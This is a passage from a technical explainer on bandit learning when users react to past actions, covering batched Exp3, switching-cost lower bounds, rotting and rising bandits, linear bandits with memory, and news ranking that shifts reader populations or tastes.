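With daily rounds, the theorem gives most sites no useful guarantee. For example, with four layouts, a 14-day memory and T = 365, the theorem doesn't apply to the default batch, because that batch would last only about two days and must be longer than the memory. The tuned batch lasts 19 or 20 days and gives a bound of about 807, more than twice the largest possible loss. Exp3 would also make only about 18 decisions in a year, too few for an algorithm that learns by random trial. This operator would probably do better with an A/B test that runs all four layouts side by side for several weeks.

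Batching also works with other algorithms. If an algorithm's standard regret is of order T^q, with q between 0 and 1, batching gives policy regret of order T^(1/(2−q)). For Exp3, q is 1/2, so the policy regret is of order T^(2/3). When prices are continuous and the loss is a convex function of the current price, one algorithm has a q of 3/4, which gives policy regret of order T^(4/5).

Arora and colleagues also extend the benchmark from a single fixed action to plans that change action up to s times, such as using one layout for most of the year and another before Christmas. To compete with these plans, they combine batching with a variant of Exp3. The changes add little regret in the batching part of the proof, because each one affects at most one batch. But the variant has a weaker regret bound than standard Exp3. In the example with a million rounds, allowing two changes raises the default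 bound from 372,500 to about 1.04 million, which is more than the number of rounds.

### Discarding the first rounds of a batch

An operator who knows m can leave the first m rounds of each batch out of the average that goes to Exp3. The remaining losses don't depend on the previous batch, so the adversary is effectively oblivious for Exp3. Any other bandit algorithm can then replace Exp3, including those whose guarantees don't cover users who react.

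On the made-up site, discarding the first three rounds of each batch lowers B's recorded loss from 0.24 to 0.2, its true long-run value. Discarding them matters more when batches are short. A four-round batch is longer than the memory of 3, but B still averages 0.5 in a batch that follows A, so it looks worse than A. In a batch that follows another batch of B, it averages 0.2. If Exp3 shows B with probability p, B's average is 0.5 − 0.3p, which is below A's 0.4 only if p is above 1/3. Exp3 starts with p = 1/2, so it has a reasonable chance of finding B, but an unlucky start could still push it towards A. Discarding the first three rounds removes this problem because B's recorded loss is then 0.2 in every batch.

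Discarding rounds doesn't remove the reaction term from the bound, because the site still incurs the losses in those rounds. It also makes the average noisier, because it leaves fewer rounds to average. With a batch of 30 and a memory of 3, the operator keeps 27 rounds, but with a batch of 15 and a memory of 14, only one is left.

### Signs that a batch is too short or too long

A batched algorithm's logs are much better for measuring memory than an ordinary bandit's. The operator can plot the average loss in the first round of layout B's batches, the second round and so on, with one curve for batches that came after a different layout and one for batches that came after another batch of B.

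On the made-up site with 30-round batches, the first curve is at 0.6 for three rounds and then drops to 0.2, while the second stays at 0.2. They meet in round 4, so the memory is 3. If the batches are too short, the curves still differ when the batch ends. With two-round batches, when B follows A, its loss is 0.6 in both rounds of the first batch, 0.6 and then 0.2 in the second, and 0.2 throughout the third. A difference between the second and third consecutive batches of the same action is another sign that the reaction reaches further back than one batch.

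If batches are too long, the curves meet early and stay together for most of the batch. The operator also sees Exp3's probabilities barely move, because it has made so few decisions, and a bad layout stays on the site for weeks after its loss is clear.

If the batch length is a multiple of seven days, every batch starts on the same weekday. Both curves then contain the same weekend dip, so the dip doesn't affect the difference between them. Every batch also has the same mix of weekdays, which makes the averages comparable.

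### Why drift and switching costs force T^(2/3)

When Arora and colleagues published the batching method in 2012, they didn't know whether a better algorithm could achieve √T, or whether plain Exp3 might do well enough without batches. A year later, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that T^(2/3) is hard to beat even when users' only reaction is a switching cost of 1 each time the action changes.

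The environment has two layouts. The first layout's loss follows a random walk, moving up or down by a random amount each round. The second layout's loss follows the same walk, but a coin toss decides whether it is always higher or always lower than the first's by a small gap of T^(−1/3).

A site learns about the gap only when it switches layouts, because the change in loss is then the random step plus or minus the gap. While it stays with one layout, it sees only a random walk. The random step has a standard deviation of 1, so n switches let the site estimate the gap with an error of about 1/√n. With a million rounds, the gap is 0.01, and the site needs about 10,000 switches to detect it. Those switches add 10,000 to its loss. If it switches far less often, it can only guess, and a wrong guess adds 0.01 in each of the million rounds, which is also 10,000. Both amounts are of order T^(2/3),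 and the proof gives an expected regret of at least T^(2/3)/40.

With ordinary random noise, the site could avoid this difficulty by showing one layout for 50,000 rounds and the other for the next 50,000, then comparing the averages. This would take only one switch. With the random walk, the comparison is useless because the general level of losses moves by much more than 0.01 in the meantime. Real sites have the same problem when seasonal changes in clicks are larger than the differences between layouts, and switching layouts every day to get around it annoys regular visitors.

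Losses should stay between 0 and 1, but after a million rounds the walk has typically moved about 1,000 from where it started. Making the steps 1,000 times smaller doesn't help, because steps that small can't hide a gap of 0.01.

Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, solved this with a walk that takes steps on several time scales. The value in round t is the value in an earlier round plus a new random step. The earlier round's number is t written in binary with its last 1 changed to a 0, so round 180 builds on round 176. With a million rounds, every value is the sum of at most 20 random steps, so the losses almost certainly stay within limits. A switch reveals the gap only if it falls between a round and the earlier round it builds on. At most 20 such pairs span any one switch, so the site still needs many switches.

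This proves that the regret is at least of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. If each switch adds c to the loss instead of 1, the bound is multiplied by c^(1/3), so making c eight times larger doubles the bound. The result also holds if every loss is 0 or 1, as with clicks.

Dekel and colleagues also prove that an algorithm with standard regret of order √T can be forced to switch actions a number of times almost proportional to T. With a switching cost, Exp3 without batching can therefore have almost linear policy regret, even against an adversary with memory 1.

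Lower bounds of this kind describe how regret grows with the number of rounds, but they are poor predictions of its size. For four layouts and a million rounds, the theorem of Dekel and colleagues gives a minimum regret of about 8, while the upper bound for a site that uses batches of the best length is many thousands. An operator can conclude that no algorithm will achieve a √T rate in general, but not that regret on a particular site will be large.

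### Rates for each type of adversary

Ignoring logarithmic factors, these are the best policy-regret rates that an algorithm can guarantee:

| Adversary | Full feedback | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | √T | √T |
| Switching cost | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Memory 1 | between √T and T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Fixed memory of 2 or more | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Unbounded memory | T | T |

Most entries come from Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, who left the gap for full feedback and memory 1 open. Dekel and colleagues confirmed the T^(2/3) entries for losses that stay between 0 and 1.

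The second row shows how bandit feedback weakens the guarantee. If a site could see the losses of all layouts, it could measure the gap between them without switching. Some sites can nearly do this with the permanent user groups described in the previous section. The groups share the same seasons, so the difference between their losses reveals the gap, and nobody in them has to change layouts. The lower bound is a problem mainly where everyone must get the same treatment, as with fares in a city.

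The T^(2/3) for full feedback and a memory of 2 is more surprising. Merhav, Ordentlich and colleagues had proved an upper bound of this order in *Sequential Strategies for Loss Functions with Memory* (2002) by limiting how often an algorithm for oblivious adversaries switches. One might have expected a better bound, because rare switching seemed to be the key to handling any bounded memory, and with full feedback it requires only √T regret.

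Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues rule this out by taking the random-walk environment and imposing its loss one round late. All actions then have the same loss in the present round, and that loss depends only on the previous two actions, so full feedback reveals no more than bandit feedback does. A website has this problem if today's clicks depend on yesterday's layout. Even if the operator knew how many clicks every layout would get today, they wouldn't know how many each would have gotten if yesterday's layout had been different.

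### An exception for stable losses

The lower bound depends on the drift. If the losses in each round are independent draws from fixed distributions and the only reaction is a switching cost, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that regret can stay at about √T with very few switches. (The exact rate has an extra factor of √(log log log T), which is close to 1 for a million rounds.)

Their algorithm works in stages of T^(1/2), T^(3/4), T^(7/8) rounds and so on. In each stage, it shows each remaining action in one unbroken block, then drops the actions whose averages are clearly worse than the best. With a million rounds, the first four stages last 1,000, about 31,600, about 178,000 and about 422,000 rounds, and a fifth stage takes up the rest. With four layouts, the algorithm therefore switches at most 20 times. Early mistakes do little harm because the first stage is short, and the later stages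 are long enough to tell apart layouts that are nearly equal.

Using long blocks would also lead the algorithm to layout B on the made-up site. In the first stage, with two layouts, B gets 500 rounds in a row and averages 0.202. But the theorem doesn't cover this case, because habit is more than a switching cost. Few sites have click rates that stay the same for a whole year, so the method is better suited to short campaigns or products with steady demand.

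### Later refinements

Coşa and Eliáš (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for MTS with Bandit Access to Multiple Predictors*, mainly study how to combine several ready-made decision procedures when the learner can consult only one at a time. They also apply their method to adversaries with memory m and prove policy regret of order (mK ln K)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

The method replaces equal batches with short bursts of testing. Most of the time, the site shows its current choice. At random times, it holds a randomly chosen action just long enough for users to adjust, records the loss at the end and returns to its current choice. With four layouts, a million rounds and a memory of 10, the paper's formula gives a probability of about 0.4% per round that the site starts a burst, so it spends about 4% of rounds testing. Most users would find this less disruptive than a new draw every 218 rounds.

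The proof counts the loss during a burst but not in the rounds just after it, when users are still reacting to the test. On the made-up site, suppose the current choice is B and a burst shows A for four rounds. Those rounds lose 0.8 compared with showing B, and the next three rounds of B lose another 1.2 because the habit is broken. Including the rounds after each burst adds a term of the same order as the existing one in the bound, so the rate still holds.

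Coşa and Eliáš describe the result as a slight improvement in the dependence on m. It does improve on the default batch length, reducing the factor m + 1 to m^(1/3). But their algorithm has to know m, and an operator who knows m can already get the factor m^(1/3) by choosing the right batch length. The bursts improve how often users see a change more than they improve the rate.

An older method by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues deals with drift within the test itself. Before trying an action for m + 1 rounds, the site shows a fixed base action for m + 1 rounds, and the algorithm uses the difference between the final losses of the two stretches. Slow changes that affect all actions therefore largely cancel. Each cycle requires 2K(m + 1) rounds of testing, or 88 rounds for four layouts and a memory of 10.

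In November 2026, *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) proved that the exact rate for switching costs is K^(1/3) T^(2/3) divided by log^(2/3)(2 + T/K), up to a constant factor. Simple batching is therefore not quite optimal, because it does not use the timing of switches. If the losses of all actions drift together, the rounds just before and after a switch are the most informative, because the losses have had little time to drift. Gan's algorithm switches between two actions at a random moment in each block and gives the rounds near the switch more weight. It also makes short detours to another action, more often after high losses, to correct for the time it spends on bad actions, and it makes at most four switches within a block.

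This refinement doesn't yet help a site with a million visits. For four layouts, the logarithm reduces the rate by a factor of about 5, but the constant in the proved upper bound is 310, which gives a bound of about 917,000. Exp3 with batches of 47 rounds has a bound of about 64,000 for the same problem. The refinement also assumes that the only effect of users' reactions is a fixed loss per switch. If users take a week to get used to a layout, the rounds just after a switch are misleading.

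## Using a known pattern of reaction to do better

Batched Exp3 handles any reaction that fades within m rounds, but its guarantee is only relative to the best fixed action. For some reactions, the best fixed action does much worse than switching between actions. The following example uses rewards, as most work on such patterns does, so higher is better. Suppose a news page has two articles, and each gives a reward of 0.8 if the page did not show it in the last round and 0.3 if it did. Always showing the same article gives 0.8 in the first round and 0.3 in each later round, for a total of 300.5 over 1,000 rounds. Alternating gives 0.8 every round, for a total of 800.

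A site that always shows the first article has zero policy regret in this example, and batches make it hard to do much better. If Exp3 is equally likely to choose either article for each batch of 30 rounds, its average reward is about 0.31 a round, because only the first round after a change of article gives a reward of 0.8. Without batches, Exp3 averages about 0.55. It shows each article roughly half the time, because an article's average reward is higher when the page shows it less often.

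Malik and colleagues use an example of this kind to argue for a stricter benchmark, the best of all possible sequences of actions. They call the shortfall complete policy regret. (They also state that repeating one action has no standard regret in their example. By their own formula it has a standard regret of T − 1, because a switch in any single round after the first would have avoided that round's loss.)

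No algorithm can keep up with the best sequence of actions unless the rewards follow some stable rule. In an example by Malik and colleagues, a coin toss decides in each round which of two actions has a loss of 0 and which has a loss of 1. The best sequence has a total loss of 0, while every algorithm loses about T/2 over T rounds, even though the losses don't depend on past actions. Models that use this stricter benchmark therefore fix how rewards depend on past actions, and most don't let this rule change over time.

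| Model | What an action's reward depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rotting bandit | Its number of plays so far; the reward never rises | A joke |
| Rising bandit | Its number of plays so far; the reward never falls | A tool that users get better at |
| Recharging or recovering bandit | The number of rounds since its last play | An article that readers welcome again after a break |
| Rebounding bandit | A satiation level that rises with each play and fades in between | A music genre |
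| Tallying bandit | Its number of plays in the last m rounds, in any way at all | An advertisement that people notice after three showings and resent after ten |

### Rewards that fall with use

In a rotting bandit, resting an action does not restore its reward. Suppose song P gives a reward of 0.9 the first time it is played and 0.1 less each time after that, while song Q always gives 0.6. The best plan for ten rounds plays P three times and Q seven times, for a total reward of 6.6. Playing only Q gives 6.0, and playing only P gives 4.5. Someone who knows the rewards can play whichever song has the highest reward now. Because a song's reward never rises, this greedy rule collects the ten highest rewards available.

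An algorithm that has to learn the rewards must decide how much old data to use. When rewards decay, old results make an action look better than it now is, but an average of only a few recent results is noisy. *Rotting Bandits* (2017) studies this problem both with and without a known family of decay curves. When the family is unknown, its method has regret of order T^(2/3) against the best sequence of actions.

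*Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues, 2018) reduces the regret to about √(KT) with an algorithm called FEWA. In each round, FEWA compares the actions' latest results, then the averages of their latest two, then three, and so on, and at each step drops any action that is clearly below the best. When the average includes every result from one of the remaining actions, FEWA stops and plays that action. Up to a logarithmic factor, √(KT) is also the best possible rate when rewards never change.

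RAW-UCB, the later algorithm that also handles content going out of date, uses a simpler rule. For each action, it averages the rewards over each window of recent results and adds a margin of error. Because rewards never rise, each sum is very likely an upper limit on the action's next reward. The algorithm keeps the lowest limit for each action, then plays the action with the highest of these.

### Rewards that rise with use

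In a rising bandit, no sequence of actions does better than playing the best fixed action in every round. An action's average reward rises the more the algorithm plays it, so dividing the rounds between two actions leaves both averages lower than they could be.

Learning is harder with rising rewards than with falling ones, because an action that has given low rewards so far may soon give high ones. *Rising Rested Bandits* (Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò, 2024) proves that any algorithm's regret can be about T/12 times the largest possible increase in reward between two plays. The usual remedy is to assume diminishing returns, so that each play raises the reward by no more than the one before. Even then, worst-case regret is at least about T/64, because an action that improves slowly may level off soon or keep improving until the end, and the two cases look the same at first.

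The results are better when rewards level off quickly. The algorithm in *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Metelli, Trovò and colleagues, 2022) forecasts each action's reward by assuming that its latest increase will repeat in every future play. Suppose an action's reward was 0.50 on its ninth play and 0.52 on its tenth. In round 40, the forecast is 0.52 + 30 × 0.02 = 1.12, which is above the maximum possible reward, so the algorithm plays the action again. If the latest increase had been 0.001, the forecast would be 0.55. With diminishing returns, the forecast is never too low. If the n-th play adds at most 1/n² and there is no noise, regret is of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. With noise, Metelli and colleagues get T^(2/3) under certain conditions.

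On the made-up site, layout A always gives a reward of 0.6, while layout B gives 0.4 for three rounds and then 0.8. B's reward rises with repeated play, as in a rising bandit, but the jump violates the assumption of diminishing returns. *Thompson Sampling-like Algorithms for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2025) does without that assumption, and the regret of its algorithms depends on how many plays the best action needs before its average reward overtakes the others. B needs seven. The site still isn't a rising bandit, however, because one round of A breaks the habit, whereas progress in a rising bandit is never lost.

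### Recovery, satiation and tallies

The two alternating articles form a recovering bandit, where the greedy rule that was ideal for songs can fail. Suppose story P gives a reward of 0 if the page showed it in the last round, 0.6 after one round of rest and 1 after two or more, while story Q always gives 0.5. The greedy rule alternates between P and Q and averages 0.55 a round. Repeating P, Q, Q averages 0.67, because P recovers fully before the page shows it again.

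If every action recovers within m rounds, a site with K actions has only about mK rewards to learn, one for each combination of action and length of rest. It can measure them in a trial phase, compute the best schedule and follow it from then on. The argument for trial-then-commit in ordinary bandits then gives regret of order T^(2/3), measured against the best sequence of actions rather than the best single action. With many articles, computing the schedule may be harder than learning the rewards.

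Satiation depends on all earlier plays of an action, not just the last. Suppose a genre's reward is 0.8 minus its satiation level, each play adds 0.2 to that level, and the level halves between rounds. The reward from each play then settles at 0.6 if the service plays the genre every round, and at about 0.73 if it plays the genre every second round.

Tallying bandits allow any relation between the reward and the count, which leaves mK unknown numbers. Without noise, an algorithm can learn them by playing each action m times in a row, and its regret is at most (m + 1)K. With noise, Malik and colleagues consider all schedules that repeat every √T rounds, at least one of which is nearly optimal. There are K^√T of these schedules, but the same mK numbers determine the value of every one. Their algorithm plays the remaining schedules that provide the most data on each number, then discards any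 schedule that is clearly worse than the best. It repeats this in increasingly long stages.

The regret is of order mK√T, ignoring logarithms, and no algorithm can guarantee less than about √(mKT). A longer memory multiplies the regret because learning mK numbers can be as hard as an ordinary bandit problem with mK actions. The result is far from practical. With four actions and a memory of 10, the upper bound, including its constants, drops below T only after about 600 billion rounds, and searching the list of schedules is infeasible well before that.

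### Linear bandits with memory

All five models treat each action separately. But someone who has heard a lot of rock may also want slightly less pop. Clerici, Laforgue and Cesa-Bianchi (2023), in *Linear Bandits with Memory*, capture such connections by describing every action with d features. The reward is

rₜ = ⟨aₜ, A(aₜ₋ₘ, …, aₜ₋₁)θ⟩ + noise

Here aₜ lists the features of the current action and θ lists the user's underlying tastes, one weight per feature. The matrix A changes those tastes according to the last m actions. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If A changes nothing, this is an ordinary linear bandit.

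Clerici and colleagues model people's reactions with the matrix A = (I + Σ aₛaₛᵀ)^γ, where I is the identity matrix and the sum covers the last m actions. People tire of what they have recently had if γ is negative, and come to like it more if γ is positive. Suppose γ = −1, m is at least 2, and a listener's tastes are 0.8 for rock and 0.6 for pop. One pure rock song lowers the reward of the next from 0.8 to 0.4, and a second lowers it to 0.27, while the reward of a pure pop song stays at 0.6.

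Clerici and colleagues argue that a pop-rock song should tire people of rock less than a pure rock song does. But in the formula, when γ = −1 and a listener likes both genres equally, the pop-rock song tires them of rock just as much, and of pop too.

Their algorithm chooses a whole block of actions at a time and learns only from the rewards after the first m rounds of each block. The original proof gave a regret bound of order T^(3/4) against the best sequence. Ann, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalized Linear Bandits with Memory* that this proof had overstated the uncertainty within a block, and that the same algorithm has regret of about √(dmT) + d√T. The first term still grows with the square root of the memory length m, so a memory four times as long doubles that term.

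In October 2026, Liu and Jia removed this multiplication. They allow A to be any bounded function of the last m actions, as long as the operator knows it. The layout example shows how useful this knowledge is. Suppose the operator knows that layout B yields half its eventual value until users have seen it three rounds in a row. The only unknown numbers are then 0.6 for layout A and 0.8 for layout B. Showing layout B once to users who are not used to it yields 0.4, which implies that it will yield 0.8 later, so the algorithm doesn't have to keep showing it to find this out.

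It treats the list of the last m actions as a state s and works as follows:

1. Estimate θ from all the data so far. For every state s and action a, compute the expected reward and add a margin for uncertainty. Call the result u(s, a).
2. Solve the Bellman equation, J(s) = maxₐ [u(s, a) + βJ(s′)], where s′ is the state that follows when the site plays a in state s, and β = 1 − 1/T is a slight discount on later rewards.
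3. In each round, play the action with the highest u(s, a) + βJ(s′).
4. Keep the estimate and the plan until the amount of information, measured by the determinant of a matrix of past features, has doubled. Then go back to step 1.

J(s) is the most the site can expect to earn from state s onwards, so step 3 trades off the current reward against the value of the next state. With T = 1,000 and the true rewards, J is 800 when users are used to B and 798.8 when they aren't. Always showing A is worth only 600, so the plan switches to B despite three rounds of low reward.

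The proof depends on the gap between the two values of J being this small. As with batches, an unfavourable history can only matter for m rounds. A new plan may start from a history that suits it badly, and changing plans every round could incur this loss repeatedly. The doubling rule prevents this by limiting the number of changes, to roughly 40 at most with two layouts and a million rounds.

Ignoring logarithms, the regret against the best sequence is

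Õ(dRS(m + 1) + σd√T)

R limits how much the memory can magnify tastes, S limits the size of θ, and σ is the noise level. The memory appears only in the first term, which does not grow with √T. Liu and Jia also prove a matching lower bound. In their hard case, an algorithm has d candidate actions to try and must repeat an action for m rounds before its rewards show whether it is good.

Including constants, the bound is about 136,000 for four layouts, a million rounds and a memory of 10, with clicks as rewards and R = S = 1. Memory accounts for only about 2,000 of this. Exp3 with batches of the best length had a bound of 138,100 for the same numbers, so at this size the main gain is the stricter benchmark. At a hundred million rounds, the bound is about 1.8 million, compared with about 3 million for batched Exp3.

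The planner still has to handle every state, even though the data don't have to cover them all. There may be billions of states unless the operator knows a shorter description of the history, such as the current run of B. For large problems without such a description, Liu and Jia suggest approximate numerical methods.

The tests use simulated data and language-model server caches, which keep recently used text ready for a fixed time. In one cache test, regret was at least 20% lower than with earlier methods. These tests show little about how the method would do on a website, because engineers know the memory rule they set for a cache, but nobody sets the rule by which readers tire of a topic.

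### Why the T^(2/3) lower bound does not apply

The lower bound for adversaries with memory relies on drifting losses, which force a site to keep switching layouts to compare them. In Liu and Jia's model, θ stays the same for the whole horizon and the noise averages out, so the site can compare results from weeks apart and rarely needs to change its plan.

The two results differ because of the fixed θ, not the type of reaction, since one can also write a switching cost as a known memory matrix and get √T when θ is fixed. An operator whose click rates change with the seasons therefore can't count on √T, however well they understand their users' habits.

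### Learning the pattern from data

An operator who doesn't know the pattern can try to learn it along with the rewards. The model of latent linear dynamics, in which each action pushes a user's hidden state a little, has the form

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + noise

rₜ = uₜᵀCxₜ + noise

The list uₜ holds the action's features, and xₜ is the hidden state. The matrix A determines how quickly the state fades, B how actions change it, and C how much a user in a given state likes each action. All three are unknown. Rebounding bandits fit this form if the state contains one satiation level per genre and a constant entry for the genres' basic appeal.

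*Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics* (2025) first estimates the system, then computes a sequence of actions and follows it. Its regret is of order T^(2/3). Finding the best sequence is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, so the paper approximates it.

Hwang and colleagues reduced the regret to about √T in October 2026 by learning throughout. Their algorithm, like that of Clerici and colleagues, plays blocks of actions. After each block, it updates its estimates and picks the next block optimistically. The proof assumes a computer can always find the best block exactly. The benchmark is the best sequence of actions fixed in advance, so it excludes plans that respond to what users do.

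Learning the pattern requires a lot of data. If the influence of an action falls by 10% a round and there are a million rounds (T), the paper's formula sets the memory to 66 rounds. With five features per action, there are 5² × 66 = 1,650 unknown numbers. The larger term in the regret bound is then about 2,100 × √T, or 2.1 million before constants, which is more than the number of rounds.

### When the pattern or its length is wrong

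Choosing between a few candidate patterns takes much less data. Clerici and colleagues run several copies of their algorithm, each with its own m and γ, and use a master algorithm to learn which copy does best. The guarantee becomes much weaker, because it compares the result with only a fraction of the best sequence's reward. That fraction is 1 divided by the square root of the ratio between the longest and shortest candidate memory. With candidates from 2 to 14 days, the ratio is 7 and the fraction is 38%. In a small simulation, the combined algorithm still came close to one given the true memory of 2. For tallying bandits, Malik and colleagues sketch a similar method that needs only an upper limit on m. It keeps the √T rate, but the regret grows faster with that limit and with the number of actions.

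If none of the candidates is right, the damage depends on the direction of the error. Suppose the planner expects B to double its reward after three rounds and, for simplicity, acts on its best estimates without any margin for uncertainty. It shows B, earns 0.4 in each of the first three rounds, and expects 0.8 in the fourth.

- If users simply dislike B, the fourth round pays 0.4 again. The planner's estimate of B's eventual reward falls to 0.57, which is below A's 0.6, and it returns to A. The mistake has cost 0.8 in total.
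- If the habit really takes ten rounds to form, the planner sees exactly the same four rewards and also returns to A. It then misses 0.2 in almost every later round.
- If the planner assumes ten rounds and the habit takes three, B's reward rises earlier than expected and the planner stays with B.

Assuming too short a memory is therefore much worse here than assuming too long a one, as it was with batches. Assuming the wrong sort of pattern can be just as bad. An algorithm for rotting bandits would treat B's first rewards of 0.4 as an upper limit on its later rewards. Even two patterns that are harmless separately can cause problems together, as with the story that goes stale and the playlist that wears out.

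An operator can check a pattern by comparing predicted and actual rewards at each number of rounds since the last layout change. Errors that cluster soon after a change suggest that the pattern or its length is wrong. It also helps to keep a small random group of users on each fixed layout. If the planned schedule earns less than the best of these groups, the operator should drop the schedule.

### Changing a layout in small steps or all at once

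A planner that chooses between A and B must accept the three bad rounds after a switch, but a site may avoid some of that loss by moving through intermediate designs. *Social Attention and The Provider's Dilemma* (Aperjis and Huberman, 2010) studies this choice for sites that want to add advertisements or fees. Let p(x) be the probability that a user stays after the inconvenience increases by x. If users get fully used to each step before the next, a total increase of D in steps of x keeps a share p(x)^(D/x) of them.

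The best number of steps depends on the shape of p. For a total increase of 2, two of the curves in the paper give very different answers:

| Steps | Users who stay if p(x) = e^(−x²) | Users who stay if p(x) = e^(−√x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 24% |
| 4 | 37% | 6% |
| 20 | 82% | 0.2% |

With the first curve, people barely notice small changes but leave over large ones. With the second, any change drives some people away, and a bigger one doesn't drive away many more. In general, small steps keep more users if the logarithm of p curves downwards, and a single step keeps more if it curves upwards. Aperjis and Huberman expect the downward curve to be more common.

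Small steps are much less attractive if users don't fully get over each one. The leftover annoyance builds up, and Aperjis and Huberman prove that with even a slight lasting effect, smaller steps no longer always keep more users. Small steps also delay the full benefit of the new design. If users need two weeks to adapt to each step, a change in 20 steps takes 38 weeks. In one worked example with a subscription fee, the first curve and later income discounted by 10% per period, the best plan has 26 increases of about 20 cents each.

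Changing a layout gradually differs from changing a fee gradually because users may have to relearn something at every step. If a site moved its menu slightly every two weeks, regular visitors would have to look for it each time, so it is probably better to make a change like that all at once. Spacing, font size or the number of recommendations could change gradually without many people noticing.

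Aperjis and Huberman suggest estimating p(x) with A/B tests on a small share of users. The operator can give random groups changes of different sizes and count how many people in each keep coming back. A bandit algorithm is a poor tool for judging the individual steps, because detecting an effect a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many users. It is better to test the complete new layout on a small group first, long enough for them to get used to it, and to plan the steps only if that group ends up better off.

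## News ranking that changes what readers want

An algorithm that ranks news can drive some readers away and attract others, or it can change the tastes of those who stay. Either way, the topics it favours get a higher click rate, and it then favours them more.

### Two loops with the same click rate

Suppose a made-up site leads with politics every day and starts with 1,000 readers. In the first version, tastes are fixed. Half the readers click on the lead story with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.4. Anyone who doesn't click leaves for good with probability 1/2. A group of n readers with click probability p therefore shrinks each day to

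n′ = n × (1 − (1 − p)/2)

so the keen group loses 10% a day and the other group 30%.

In the second version, nobody leaves, and all 1,000 readers start with a click probability of 0.6. Each day of politics moves that probability a sixteenth of the way towards 1:

p′ = p + (1 − p)/16

| Day | Readers (fixed tastes) | Clicks | Click rate | Readers (changing tastes) | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
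| 1 | 1,000 | 600 | 60.0% | 1,000 | 600 | 60.0% |
| 2 | 800 | 500 | 62.5% | 1,000 | 625 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 650 | 422 | 64.9% | 1,000 | 648 | 64.8% |
| 4 | 536 | 360 | 67.2% | 1,000 | 670 | 67.0% |

The click rates are almost identical. Total clicks move in opposite directions, but the difference won't show up on a site that gains new readers as fast as it loses old ones.

Following individual readers over time can also mislead. In the version with fixed tastes, about 79% of the 536 readers still there on day 4 had clicked on day 1, compared with 67% on day 4. The rate fell because people who clicked on day 1 were more likely to stay, but an operator could mistake the drop for a loss of interest in politics. To avoid this, the operator has to follow everyone who was there at the start, which means finding and surveying some of those who left. The experiment on X's feed reduced this problem by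 paying people to stay on their assigned feed.

### Who comes and who leaves

Shah, Blanchet and Johari (2018), in *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities*, study a site whose satisfied readers attract others like them. Let Nₐ be the number of clicks on topic a so far, plus a number for its initial popularity. The next visitor wants topic a with probability

Nₐ^α / (N₁^α + … + N_K^α)

where α sets how strongly success attracts more of the same. Visitors never click on a topic they don't want.

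Suppose α = 1 and two topics, politics and sport, each start with a popularity of 1. When shown the topic they want, half of the visitors who want politics click, and 90% of those who want sport do. If the site shows politics to its first three visitors and all three click, the chance that the next visitor wants politics rises from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and then 4/5. Politics then gets a click with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and sport with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Politics now looks more than twice as good as sport, but a site that had shown sport from the start would approach 0.9 clicks per visitor.

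Shah and colleagues measure policy regret, because they compare algorithms with a site that always shows the best topic and has the readers that topic attracts. They prove that UCB, a standard method that picks the action with the highest plausible average, may never get a click on the best topic, so its regret is linear. Their algorithm always shows the topic with the fewest clicks during a trial phase, which keeps both kinds of reader coming, and then commits to one topic.

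With α = 1, this reduces regret to about (ln T)², up to smaller logarithmic factors. Any good algorithm has to try each topic about ln T times, so the losing topic collects about ln T clicks. After t more rounds, the people those clicks attract still make up about (ln T)/t of the visitors. Adding this up over all rounds gives (ln T)², or about 190 for a million rounds, ignoring constants. The memory is unbounded here, which in general rules out sublinear policy regret, but this model allows it because new clicks dilute the old ones.

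A system has less room for error when its choices can drive users away. *Batched Bandits with Crowd Externalities* (2021) points out that a site testing an unpopular option, such as more advertising, could keep exploring until no users remain.

Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits*, count the clicks a site gets from each reader before they leave. If all readers are alike, and each clicks on a topic with probability P and leaves with probability Λ after not clicking, a site showing only that topic gets an average of P/(Λ(1 − P)) clicks per reader. A topic with P = 0.5 that loses every reader who doesn't click gets 1 click per reader. A topic with P = 0.4 that loses only half of them gets 1.33, despite its lower click rate.

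The problem is harder when readers differ and the site can't tell them apart. In the paper's example, everyone leaves after the first story they don't click on, and the click probabilities are as follows (the topic names are added here):

| Topic | First type (40% of readers) | Second type (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Sport | 0.4 | 0.39 |

Sport is the better opening story, with a click probability of 0.394 against 0.368 for economics. But readers of the first type are slightly more likely than other readers to click on sport and stay. After six sport stories, their share of the remaining readers has risen from 40% to 44%, although nobody's taste has changed. The best plan is then to switch to economics. An economics story is still a little less likely to get a click than another sport story, but the readers who like economics will stay longer.

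Both "always sport" and "always economics" fall short of this plan by a fixed amount per reader, so their regret is linear. For "always sport" the shortfall is only about 17 clicks per million readers, so the example matters more for theory than for practice. To find the right plan, Ben-Porat and colleagues treat each possible switching time as an action and each reader's whole stay as a round. Few readers stay long, so for T readers about ln T plans are enough, and regret is of order √T, ignoring logarithms.

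### A simulation with both loops

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a simulated news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Each reader type x has a loyalty score g and a list of interests W. When a reader of type x visits and sees an article of type y at the top, two things change:

gₓ′ = gₓ + 0.03 × Wₓᵧ

Wₓᵧ′ = Wₓᵧ + 0.003

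The simulation then rescales the interests of type x so that their squares add up to 1. The chance that the next visitor is of type x is proportional to e raised to the power gₓ.

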